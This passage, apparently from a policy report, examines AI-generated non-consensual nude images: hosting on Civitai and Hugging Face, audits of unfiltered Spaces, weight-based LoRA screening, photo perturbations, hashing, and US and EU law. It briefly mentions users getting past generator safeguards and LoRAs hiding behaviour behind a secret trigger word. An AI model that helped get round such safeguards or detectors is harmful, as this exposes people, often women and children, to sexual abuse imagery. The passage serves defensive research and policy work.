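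- Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, whereas there is no lawful way to get a fake nude of a classmate. He might give up, or he might search harder.
- A rise in sales doesn't show how far piracy fell. If people made 200 illegal downloads for every 100 sales, 12 extra sales would replace at most 6 percent of the downloads, assuming each buyer had skipped one download.
- A film fan needs a new link for every film, but a person who has downloaded a model can use it for years.

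The piracy research shows that inconvenience changes what some people do, but not how many people it would stop here. The stronger reply to the objection is that if developers accept it, each can use the others' carelessness as a reason to skip safeguards. Every new generation of models then comes out unprotected, so people can avoid safeguards without settling for a worse model.

### What would be lost without open models

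Developers still have good reasons to release their weights. Kamachee et al. and Casper et al. both defend open models because such models let outsiders study AI and keep a few companies from controlling it. For example, researchers developed concept erasure, GIFT and Patronus on copies of Stable Diffusion, and independent researchers could show where erasure fails because they had the weights too. Artists and small companies also depend on models that they can adapt and that no operator can withdraw.

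Staged release and outside testing are harder for a university group than for Alibaba, so it is unreasonable to demand the same of both. A company that can afford to train a leading video model can afford to host it for a few months before releasing the weights, pay outside testers to try to get past its safeguards, and publish what they find. A small group can reasonably do less if its model is no better than those already available, because releasing it adds little danger.

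## What can the sites that host models and add-ons do?

Developers can't withdraw model weights once they are public, but most people still get them from a hosting platform. Hugging Face and Civitai make original models, retrained variants and LoRAs easy to find through search, tags, sample pictures and popularity rankings. If one hobbyist uploads a LoRA trained on pictures of an actress, thousands of strangers can find it by searching her name.

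Hugging Face also runs models for people. Its Spaces are demos that outside developers build and anyone can use free in a browser. By July 2026 the site had 1.5 million Spaces and more than 2.9 million models, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). Someone who uses a Space doesn't download the model, even if its weights are open, so the host has more control over a Space than over a downloaded file. The host can block a request, check a picture or shut the demo down.

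### Counting models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected every model on Civitai that its maker had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, four in five of them LoRAs, with about 14.9 million downloads in total. Nearly all were meant to make realistic pictures of an identifiable person. Not all of those people were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

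It is unknown how many of the downloads led to sexual images. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images and relied on what the makers wrote. About 14.5 percent of the models had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2 percent had "nude", but Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so makers had a reason to avoid explicit labels. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women and 14 depicted performers in adult films.

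Hawkins and colleagues then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux (the first FLUX models) on both sites.

| Variants made to depict real people | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

Women were the subjects of 96 percent of these. The gap between the sites is probably real, but its size is uncertain, because the researchers counted only LoRAs on Civitai and used different popularity cut-offs for the two sites. They would also have missed any model with an uninformative name.

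A small group made most of the "Celebrity" models. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded one, about half had uploaded only one, and the rest accounted for 96 percent of the models. One user had uploaded 975. Banning persistent uploaders would remove many models while affecting few accounts, at least until those people opened new ones.

Civitai's rules at the time covered the sample pictures on a model's page but not what the model could make. A LoRA of an actress was therefore allowed, whatever it could generate, as long as the sample pictures showed her clothed. Civitai was much stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models built for CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on either site that was openly designed to make realistic pictures of minors. They take this as a sign that a host can keep material out when it tries, though a search of names and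 descriptions can miss disguised files.

### The Civitai ban

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. The company attributed the decision partly to new rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It was also under pressure from payment processors and risked losing the ability to take card payments. Its policy had long said that everyone has a right to their own likeness, but the company applied that to the models themselves only after it faced these pressures, among other things.

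Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models, according to Wagner and Cetinić (2026), two University of Zurich researchers whose study, *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, covered more than 230,000 models and 40 million images from the site. Their number is higher than Hawkins and colleagues' count, which stopped five months earlier and included only models with the "Celebrity" tag.

The company had given uploaders a short notice period, which volunteers used to organise an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that the volunteers had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face and disguised them so that nobody browsing the site would recognise them.

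Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* pointed out that the company's executives had condemned deepfake pornography in a magazine article the year before. It isn't clear what the site's rules said. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents, but 404 Media found nothing that explicitly forbade models of real people. The company may have changed the wording, or the two sources may have read it differently. Kamachee and colleagues report that Hugging Face took down some models only after nearly five months and several requests.

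### Did the ban just move the problem?

The 5,000 models found on Hugging Face are at most a tenth of the 50,000 that were deleted, so most apparently did not reappear there. That is encouraging, but the file count may understate how much survived. The journalist could find only copies that the volunteers had indexed, and there are archives elsewhere. Downloads are also concentrated in a few models. In Hawkins and colleagues' data, the 100 most popular models were 0.3 percent of the total but had 9.6 percent of the downloads. If the volunteers saved the popular models first, a tenth of the files could meet far more than a tenth of the demand.

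A rough way to think about it is

$$\text{use that remains} = s \times f$$

where $s$ is the surviving models' share of the old downloads, and $f$ is the fraction of people wanting them who still manage to find them. If the copies had half of the old downloads but only one person in five can find them, 10 percent of the use remains. With $s=0.8$ and $f=0.7$, it is 56 percent. Nobody has published either number. My guess would be that $f$ fell a good deal, since searching Hugging Face for an actress's name no longer leads to the disguised copy of her model, but people who were already regulars on Civitai probably knew where to ask.

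The ban also closed the largest public outlet for new models. Makers had uploaded almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024 alone. A LoRA generally works only with the base model it was made for, or a closely related one, so an archive of old LoRAs becomes less useful as people move to better generators.

Hugging Face could have stopped many of the copies with little effort. Civitai identifies every file by an exact hash. If it had shared the hashes of the models it deleted, other hosts could have refused identical copies automatically, much as developers already do with known CSAM. A changed file would get through, but volunteers who upload thousands of files in bulk probably don't alter each one.

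### The audit of Hugging Face

The AI Forensics demo that attracted mostly sexual requests was one of three tests that Bouchaud and Semenzin ran in the summer of 2026.

They looked for safeguards first. On 25 June they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce pictures or video. About 15 of nearly 500 Spaces (3 percent) showed signs of checking their output, most of them with Stable Diffusion's old safety checker. No Space checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph. The language model may have misread some of the code, and a Space that sends its requests to another company's server could have a filter there that doesn't appear in its own code.

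A missing filter matters less if the model itself won't produce nudity. The researchers therefore asked each of the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces, in one plain sentence, to undress an AI-generated woman in a picture. Seven complied, and the other two might have done so on a second attempt. Nine is a small number, but these were the models a visitor would find first. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

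For the third test, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces and logged what people asked for during one week. The Spaces returned an error message every time instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. An open-weight AI model from Google sorted them, and the researchers checked a sample by hand, though they don't report how often the model was wrong.

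| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Seeking to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of the sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of the sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets in 95 percent of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Only 3.6 percent of requests involved a recognisable person, such as a celebrity. Some of the uploaded pictures may have been AI-generated, but the researchers couldn't tell how many.

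The share across the whole site could be lower than 73 percent, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call that figure a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces for sexual use. Someone whom other services have refused has more reason to try an unfamiliar editor than someone who wants to remove a background and can use any well-known one. People who got an error message may also have reworded the request and tried again, which would count twice. The researchers kept no account details or addresses, to protect users' privacy, so nobody can say how many people sent the 1,081 requests. The result is good evidence that abusive demand reaches ordinary-looking Spaces quickly, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the share across the whole site.

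### Could Hugging Face filter its Spaces?

AI Forensics told Hugging Face about the findings before publishing them. WIRED covered the audit in July 2026. Hugging Face did not answer many of its questions about moderation, though some pages promoting nudifiers disappeared after WIRED contacted the company. Two days later, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to the chief executive. Her letter, on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites the company's reported statements that it was working to close a "gap" in how some developers of editing tools adopt safeguards, and that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was not technically possible. She asked what the company had tried and requested a reply by 20 August. In France, the High Commissioner for Childhood referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police reporting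 service Pharos, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

Bouchaud told WIRED that the company could easily filter inputs and outputs. Both sides probably overstate their case. Developers write their own code for Spaces, so a single filter that handles every prompt and picture across 1.5 million of them would be hard to build. The host could instead require a working output filter in any public Space that edits photographs of people, supply that filter ready-made, and test the popular Spaces before recommending them.

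About a week after publishing the audit, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make NCII. In an update to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) project page, it reported that it had run the prototype on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could, but it gave no error rates. Even a mediocre test would help decide which Spaces a person should look at first.

### Screening a LoRA without making a picture

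Testing a Space for adult nudity is fairly simple because the tester can use an invented adult. But a host that suspects a LoRA of producing CSAM can't test it by generating an image, and it can't rely on the LoRA's description either. AISI researchers surveyed 63,288 image LoRAs on a large platform and found that only 21 percent came with a detailed training record. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, instead look for traces of the training subject in the numbers that make up the file.

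A LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding $\Delta W = BA$. Any such change can be split into simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

In each part, $v$ is the input pattern that sets off the change, $u$ is the direction in which it pushes the layer's output, and $\sigma$ is its strength. The researchers keep only $u_1$, the leading left singular vector, which describes the main thing that the LoRA adds. For a tiny example, take

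$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

An input of $(1,0)$ adds $(3,4)$ to the output, and an input of $(0,1)$ adds nothing. Here $u_1=(0.6,\,0.8)$, which is $(3,4)$ shrunk to length 1. Doubling every number in the matrix makes the LoRA twice as strong but leaves $u_1$ unchanged.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the software does this for 16 matrices in the cross-attention layers and joins the results into a list of 12,480 numbers. A simple classifier then learns to match these lists to kinds of subject. An ordinary processor can do the calculation without anyone running the model or seeing a picture.

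To train the classifier without illegal material, the researchers made 300 harmless LoRAs from synthetic faces of adults, youths and children. They measured its accuracy with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It has a convenient meaning: if $s$ is the classifier's score for "child",

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr[\,s(\text{child LoRA})>s(\text{other LoRA})\,]$$

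The score averaged 0.993 over the three age groups, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Separate classifiers for SDXL and a FLUX model scored 0.987 and 0.978.

A host would also need to know how often the screen raises false alarms. The researchers ran the age classifier on 627 LoRAs of birds, textures and other unrelated subjects, and it didn't confidently assign any of them to an age group. With a sample of that size, the true false alarm rate could still be almost 0.5 percent. At that rate, a host that screened 446,000 LoRAs a year, as many as people trained through Civitai in 2024, would get about 2,100 false alarms, or six a day, which a small team could review.

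### What nobody has tested

Africa and colleagues did not test the method on a LoRA that makes CSAM. Their classifier recognises children, not abuse, so it could flag a LoRA made to illustrate a picture book with realistic children. A host would need to combine it with a second classifier for sexual content, and it is an open question whether the two would work on a file that mixes both subjects. Hotlines or the police would have to help answer it.

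Real uploads are also more mixed than the test files, each of which had a single subject. When the researchers mixed pictures of adults and children, the classifier rated "child" as the more likely label only once children made up about 55 percent of the training pictures. A LoRA with a smaller share could fall below the threshold. Accuracy also dropped when the pictures came from a different source. A bird detector scored 0.957 when its training and test files came from the same two collections, but 0.77 or 0.85 when the test birds came from a new collection. The age results all come from one collection of faces, so 0.993 is probably optimistic for files in circulation.

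Crude attempts to disguise a file barely changed the scores, but two other methods worked moderately well, and the researchers have withheld the details. They also tested LoRAs whose training took effect only in response to a secret word. For these, the average AUROC fell to 0.83, though it was 0.96 for children. That average is still much better than chance, which is 0.5 for AUROC. The paper gives chance as 0.33, which is the baseline for guessing among three groups.

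The screen is less useful against fake nudes of adults. It might learn to detect LoRAs of people in general, but the researchers didn't test whether it could identify a particular woman, and the weights contain no record of whether she consented.

### What each measure costs lawful users

A host can screen uploads, take files down, restrict who may upload or download them (gating), or leave them up but rank them low in search results. All four measures affect people who have done nothing wrong, in different ways.

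| Measure | Who bears the cost | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Makers of files that the software wrongly flags | Time, or the upload if nobody reviews the flag |
| Takedown | Makers and users of lawful files that the host removes | The file, and any project that depends on it |
| Gating | Everyone who has to pass the check | Time and some privacy |
| Search demotion | Makers of lawful files that the host ranks low | Part of their audience |

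Screening places little burden on most people as long as a flag leads to a review rather than automatic deletion. The review is difficult, however, because the reviewer is not allowed to generate an image to settle the matter. She can instead look at the uploader's other files, ask what the LoRA is for, or refer a serious case to a hotline.

Removing a whole category of files affects more people who have legitimate uses for them. Two of the models that Civitai deleted depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media observes that people might want those for satire. Performers who had made LoRAs of themselves would also be affected. Removing single files after a complaint spares these users, but then the victim has to find the file, which is close to impossible if the uploader has disguised it.

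Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who uploads a model of a real person to show evidence that the person agreed. This seems the fairest rule for private individuals. It would let a woman publish a LoRA of herself but block one made of a classmate without consent. The host would have to store the evidence safely. A site could exempt political satire and still forbid sexual uses. Making every downloader register is harder to justify, because it reduces all users' privacy and doesn't stop anyone from passing on a copy.

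Search demotion does the least damage when the host misjudges a file, since the file stays up and the host can reverse the decision. The research on piracy suggests it would deter some casual users. It would do little about the disguised models on Hugging Face, which people weren't finding through the site's search. Demotion therefore suits files that look suspicious but haven't been reviewed. Once a reviewer has confirmed that a model exists to undress a real person, no benefit to lawful users justifies leaving it up, even at the bottom of the results.

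## Can photographs be protected in advance, and fakes removed afterwards?

Someone with a working generator on his own computer no longer needs a hosting platform, but he usually needs a photograph of a particular person to make a fake nude of her. She can try to make her photographs useless to an AI editor before anyone downloads them. If a fake appears anyway, she can ask websites to remove it.

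### Spoiling a photograph for the editor

A protective perturbation is a change to a photograph that is too small for people to notice but disrupts an AI editor. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version, PhotoGuard, in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. PhotoGuard looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the photograph's latent, the compressed version that the editor works on, resemble that of a plain grey picture:

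$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-z_{\text{grey}}\rVert^2$$

$x$ is the photograph, $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $z_{\text{grey}}$ is the latent of the grey picture. $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the researchers set the limit at 16, so a value of 120 can end up between 104 and 136. In each of 200 small steps, the software calculates how to adjust every pixel to bring the photograph's latent closer to $z_{\text{grey}}$, then trims any change that exceeds the limit.

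Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced visibly unrealistic edits of photographs protected with PhotoGuard, but some still followed the prompt. In an edit meant to show two men from a tennis match at a wedding, the men still appeared in wedding suits, with obvious flaws. A version of PhotoGuard that targets the whole generation process kept the suits from appearing, but it needs much more memory.

A distorted nude of a recognisable woman could still humiliate her, so tests of photo protection shouldn't count distortion alone as success. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) criticises researchers for measuring how different the edited picture looks rather than whether the unwanted edit failed. Researchers also mostly test harmless edits, such as adding snow, which give only indirect evidence about whether protection prevents undressing.

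### Resizing, compression and newer models

People share photographs of 10 megapixels or more, and image editors first shrink them to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so fine protective noise largely cancels out. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the noise is spread evenly over fine and coarse detail, halving a photograph's width leaves a quarter of the noise's energy, and reducing the width to an eighth leaves 1/64.

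They tested several protections on 160 photographs using image editors from the FLUX.2 family. For each photograph, they compared the edit of the protected copy with the edit of the original using LPIPS, which measures how different two images look. A score of 0 means no difference, and a higher score means the protection disrupted the edit more. The table gives the results for the smallest editor.

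| Protection | Width halved | Width cut to an eighth |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Best earlier method, adapted for resizing | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Guo and colleagues' method | 0.46 | 0.47 |

At each step, the method focuses on the image size where protection is currently weakest. This solves much of the resizing problem, but compression still weakens the protection. In a smaller test, ordinary JPEG compression cut the method's worst score from 0.40 to 0.15, about the same as the best earlier method's worst score without compression.

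Other researchers report better results. *DIA* (2025) found that its protection weakened only slightly after compression, cropping and resizing, though it used different editors and measures. *DiE-VL* (2026) tested its protection on two newer editors, scoring how well edits worked after the protected photographs had been fairly strongly compressed. The score was 75 percent lower with its protection than with a rival one on one editor, but only 23 percent lower on the other. The owner of a photograph doesn't know which editor someone will use, so she can't choose a protection to suit it.

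A perturbation also may not work on models other than the one it was computed for. Guo and colleagues' protection worked on three FLUX.2 editors because all three share an encoder. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that PhotoGuard and similar methods failed on the hosted editors of OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers instead altered photographs so that the services' own filters would mistake them for sexual content. The services then refused more than 88 percent of edit requests, and at least 72 percent after routine processing such as compression and cropping. The researchers also found that deliberate attempts to remove the protection could often weaken it considerably.

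This is clever, but it helps least with fake nudes, because ChatGPT and Gemini already refuse plain requests for them and a nudifier may have no filter to trigger. Nasery and colleagues found that their method gave little protection against a model on the attacker's own computer. A social network might also mistake a protected photograph for pornography and block its owner from posting it.

### Photographs that nobody protected

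The protection works only on the copy it was added to. A student can protect the pictures she posts from now on, but not the copies other people have already saved. Her school also publishes her portrait, her friends post pictures from parties, and a classmate can photograph her himself. Suppose 200 photographs of her are online and she replaces 140 with protected copies. The classmate, who needs only one photograph to make a fake, still has 60 to choose from.

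She also can't update the protection after someone has downloaded the photograph. Salman and colleagues warn that their perturbations may not work on future models, so an offender can keep a protected picture until a better editor comes out. They want developers to take over this protection by offering people a tool and training every new model to respond to perturbations made for older ones. A hosted service could do this, but someone could probably train the response out of an open-weight model, and an offender could also choose a model whose developer never took part.

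Protecting photographs is also slow. Guo and colleagues' method takes about three minutes for a 17-megapixel photograph on a data-centre graphics processor, so 500 photographs would take about a day. A social network protecting 100 million such uploads a day would need roughly 200,000 of these processors running continuously.

### Blocking copies of a known fake

Once a fake exists, the victim can try to stop it from spreading with perceptual hashes, the fingerprints that developers also use to find known CSAM in training data. StopNCII.org, a free service for adults, applies them to intimate images:

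1. The victim selects the picture on her own phone or computer, and software there computes its hash. The picture never leaves her device.
2. StopNCII adds the hash to a list that it shares with participating companies.
3. The companies compare the list with pictures on their sites and block those that match.

NCMEC's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* describes Take It Down, a similarly named but separate service for intimate images taken of people before they turned 18.

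To compute a simple perceptual hash, software shrinks a picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares and records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each of the others, giving 64 bits. Two pictures might count as a match if no more than 10 bits differ. If the bits of unrelated pictures agreed only by chance, two such pictures would match about once in 100 million comparisons.

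Suppose the student gets hold of the fake her classmate made and submits its hash. Someone else uploads a smaller, compressed copy whose hash differs in 3 bits, and the site blocks it. The classmate then uses the same school portrait to generate another fake, with a different pose and background. Its hash differs in 29 bits, so it gets through, although everyone at school would recognise her just as easily. The site could catch it by allowing 29 differing bits, but it would then block more than a quarter of unrelated pictures too. Real services use longer hashes, which make fewer mistakes, but they still identify a picture, not the person in it.

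Hashing therefore works best when the harm comes from one picture spreading widely. It can also help against blackmail. If an offender sends a victim a fake, she can compute its hash from that copy and submit it before he posts the picture. He can still use a site that doesn't take part, or make another fake.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

StopNCII relies on companies that choose to take part, but the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes removal on request a legal duty. It defines a digital forgery as an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with software, and that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real one. A fake nude based on a school portrait qualifies if it is realistic enough. A crude cartoon probably doesn't, however hurtful. The definition is less clear about a realistic fake with a visible AI label.

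The first of the Act's two main parts makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including digital forgeries. This part took effect when the president signed the law on 19 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). It also covers threats to publish such images, but not making one and keeping it.

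The other part has applied since 19 May 2026 to websites and apps where users post content. They must give people a way to report intimate images of themselves, and must remove the image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. The duty to remove identical copies doesn't cover a new fake of the same person, so that person has to send another request.

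The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty. It wrote to major platforms shortly before the deadline and opened a website for complaints. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudifiers, because they appeared to give victims no way to request removal. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have sued or fined anyone under the Act. A company that offers a nudifier could comply with the Act by adding a removal form and keep selling fakes. Stopping it from making them would take laws aimed at the generators themselves.

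The Act may still discourage some people from sharing NCII. In her interview with DiResta and colleagues, Elissa Redmiles recalls moderators of online communities for AI-made sexual content who struggled to enforce rules against NCII. The prospect of legal trouble under the Act motivated them and helped them justify the rules to members.

### Does the Act invite wrongful removal?

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that NCII is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". A platform risks a large fine if it ignores a valid removal request, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no right to contest the removal.

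As a rough illustration, suppose a post is worth five cents to a platform, and the FTC penalises only one in 10,000 failures to act on a valid request. The expected fine for ignoring a valid request is about $5.31. Even if only one request in 100 is valid, ignoring a request costs the platform about 5.3 cents on average, slightly more than losing the post. Checking each request properly would cost more than either, so a platform that cares only about money will remove nearly everything people report.

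False reports are a realistic concern. Redmiles says that activists have reported sex workers' content in large numbers to get it taken down, which can cost people their income. She adds that platforms can usually spot such campaigns from other signals. Miers wrote a year before the removal duty began, so she was predicting what platforms would do, not measuring how often they have removed lawful pictures.

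The objection is a much better reason to change the procedure than to drop the duty to remove images. Congress could penalise knowingly false requests and let people appeal after their pictures are removed. Victims would still get a quick response, and people who lost lawful posts could get them back.

### How much work falls to the victim?

A victim can't report a fake until she knows it exists. Redmiles calls this a big problem with AI-made images, since people may never find out about pictures that strangers made of them. Ding and colleagues cite a survey of American schools in which such images spread through direct messages, texts and emails as well as public posts. A victim can't search her classmates' phones, and websites can't delete pictures saved on them.

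Once she has found the fake, she has to contact each site separately. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, a typical request page, requires a signature, the location of the picture, a statement that she didn't consent, and contact details. Giving these to a well-known company is reasonable, but a victim may also have to give her name and contact details to the nudifier that made the picture. If a site misses the deadline, she can complain to the FTC, as its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. Some sites specialise in NCII or ignore requests, and she may be unable to get the picture removed from them.

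Frightened people may also pay for help that doesn't work. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) sued a company that offered to help victims of sexual blackmail, accusing it of misleading customers into believing it would identify the offenders and end the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities.

Websites could take over much of this work. The FTC advises them to hash the images they remove so that the same pictures can't reappear, according to the National Law Review. If they also shared those hashes with one another, a victim could report a fake once and have every participating site look for it. Playboy's page lets an authorised representative file a removal request, so a student doesn't have to describe the picture to strangers herself. Adding protective perturbations would be harder for websites because of the computing required, and because a site can protect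 only the photographs people upload to it.

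## What does the law require of those who make and use image generators?

In late December 2025, people on X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok, the site's chatbot, to redraw the women in bikinis, underwear or less. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, so the number of fake nudes was much smaller.

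Because Grok is a hosted service, its operator could have switched the feature off. Instead, on 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make abusive images. Five days later X announced that Grok would stop editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. But the sexualised images that Fontana and colleagues confirmed date from February and March, so this didn't fully work either.

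Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation. The European Commission opened another under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The EU's AI Act already listed prohibited practices, but making fake nudes wasn't one of them. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that members of the European Parliament pushed for a ban, and that Grok drew more public attention to the problem than any of the small nudifier sites had. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

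### What the EU prohibits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act. Each prohibits placing certain AI systems on the market, putting them into service, and using them.

Point (ba), on NCII, covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. Consent must be explicit and specific to the generated material, so a woman who once posed nude for a photographer hasn't thereby agreed to let anyone generate new pictures of her.

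"Realistic" describes the person, not the scene, so the ban covers a convincing nude of a politician standing on the Moon but not a cartoon of him. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban doesn't cover partly nude pictures that show none of these and no sexual activity, which excludes much of what people asked Grok for. Operators can check this rule with software, but a woman whom strangers have stripped to her underwear in a picture may see little difference between that and a nude.

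Paragraph 1b also excludes edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. Using AI to brighten a stolen nude photograph doesn't trigger the ban, though sharing the photograph may still be a crime.

Point (bb) covers CSAM, as defined in an older criminal-law directive, 2011/93/EU. The child doesn't have to be identifiable, or even real, and consent is irrelevant. The only exception is for conduct that national law recognises as legitimate, such as some police work.

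### When is a generator itself illegal?

Plenty of ordinary generators could make such images if nobody stopped them, so paragraph 1a narrows both bans. A provider breaks the law in one of two situations:

1. Making such images is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system's design, training or features make them a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse.

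EU laws begin with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles but can't override them. In recital 12, the European Union lists safeguards that a provider could use:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- safe prompt design and controls on the output
- checks on prompts while the system is running
- software that classifies and filters content
- restrictions on use
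- detection of abuse
- a way for people to report harmful material, and action on the reports

These are examples, so a provider doesn't need all eight, and having all eight doesn't guarantee compliance. The safeguards have to match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. "Sufficiently reduce" is easier to satisfy than "reliably prevent", the phrase in the article itself, and neither has a numerical threshold. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT's two checks together missed harmful images in a little under 0.9 percent of attempts. A regulator could regard that as about as good as current filters get, or as a reproducible failure, since a patient user will eventually succeed. The reference to the state of the art favours the more lenient view.

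After release, the provider must still respond if people report misuse or find a way around the safeguards. Recital 12 suggests that operators who keep control of their system, for instance by offering it through a website, could also track and report misuse. Corrections must be reasonable for the system, taking into account how the provider distributed it, "such as open-source releases". This standard allows for developers being unable to repair copies on other people's computers, but it doesn't excuse open-source developers altogether. As Alexandersson (2026) points out in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, on a Swedish digital-rights site, the AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 5.

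### Does the ban reach someone at home?

For users, the prohibition depends on purpose. Paragraph 1a prohibits use only when a "deployer" sets out to make NCII or CSAM, whether with a nudifier or by getting past a lawful generator's safeguards. Someone who asks for a beach scene and accidentally gets nudity hasn't broken the rule, nor has someone who uses a badly protected generator to draw landscapes.

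Alexandersson concludes that generating a fake nude of someone on a home computer directly violates the AI Act. This is doubtful, because the new Regulation did not change the definition of a deployer, which excludes private, non-professional users and so also exempts them from the labelling duty. A court might read the ban more broadly, because otherwise it would not cover most of the people who make these images.

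Criminal law covers part of the gap. Directive (EU) 2024/1385 gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making a sexual deepfake and then sharing it publicly, if it is likely to cause serious harm. Making a fake nude of an adult without sharing it may therefore be legal in some countries. The law on CSAM is stricter and is being tightened. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international network of reporting hotlines, describes a provisional deal of June 2026 to revise the 2011 directive. The new version would cover AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM. The EU still has to adopt it formally, and member states then have to write it into their own laws.

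### How large are the fines?

A violation can cost up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The higher limit applies to most companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

The limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million. A nudifier with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, less than four weeks' sales.

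The lower cap on fines is sensible for an honest start-up whose filter failed, but it is close to a modest tax on a small company whose whole business is illegal. An order to take the site off the market would hurt such a company far more, and member states can add criminal penalties.

### Four cases

| Case | Likely answer | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A nudifier site | Illegal, unless it reliably obtains the depicted person's consent | What counts as proof of consent |
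| A general hosted generator | Legal with good safeguards | How many failures are too many |
| Bare open weights | Probably outside the ban | When weights and software together become a "system" |
| A LoRA made for undressing | Illegal inside an app, unclear as a separate file | Whether the file is a "system", and whether sharing it is commercial |

A nudifier is the clearest case. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's advertising as well as its instructions, so a site can't promise to undress anyone and then claim in its terms of service that it does something else. Recital 12 leaves room for services that make intimate images of consenting people, provided they can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, but a box ticked by the uploader records only the uploader's claim that the person consented.

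For a general hosted generator, the outcome depends on the second situation in paragraph 1a. In January 2026 Grok would probably have failed, at least for requests that exposed intimate parts. The misuse was foreseeable because it was happening in public, and anyone could reproduce it with a short message. ChatGPT's layered checks give it a much better case. Köver notes that people can still get past OpenAI's and Google's blocks, so both companies will have to keep fixing the gaps that others find.

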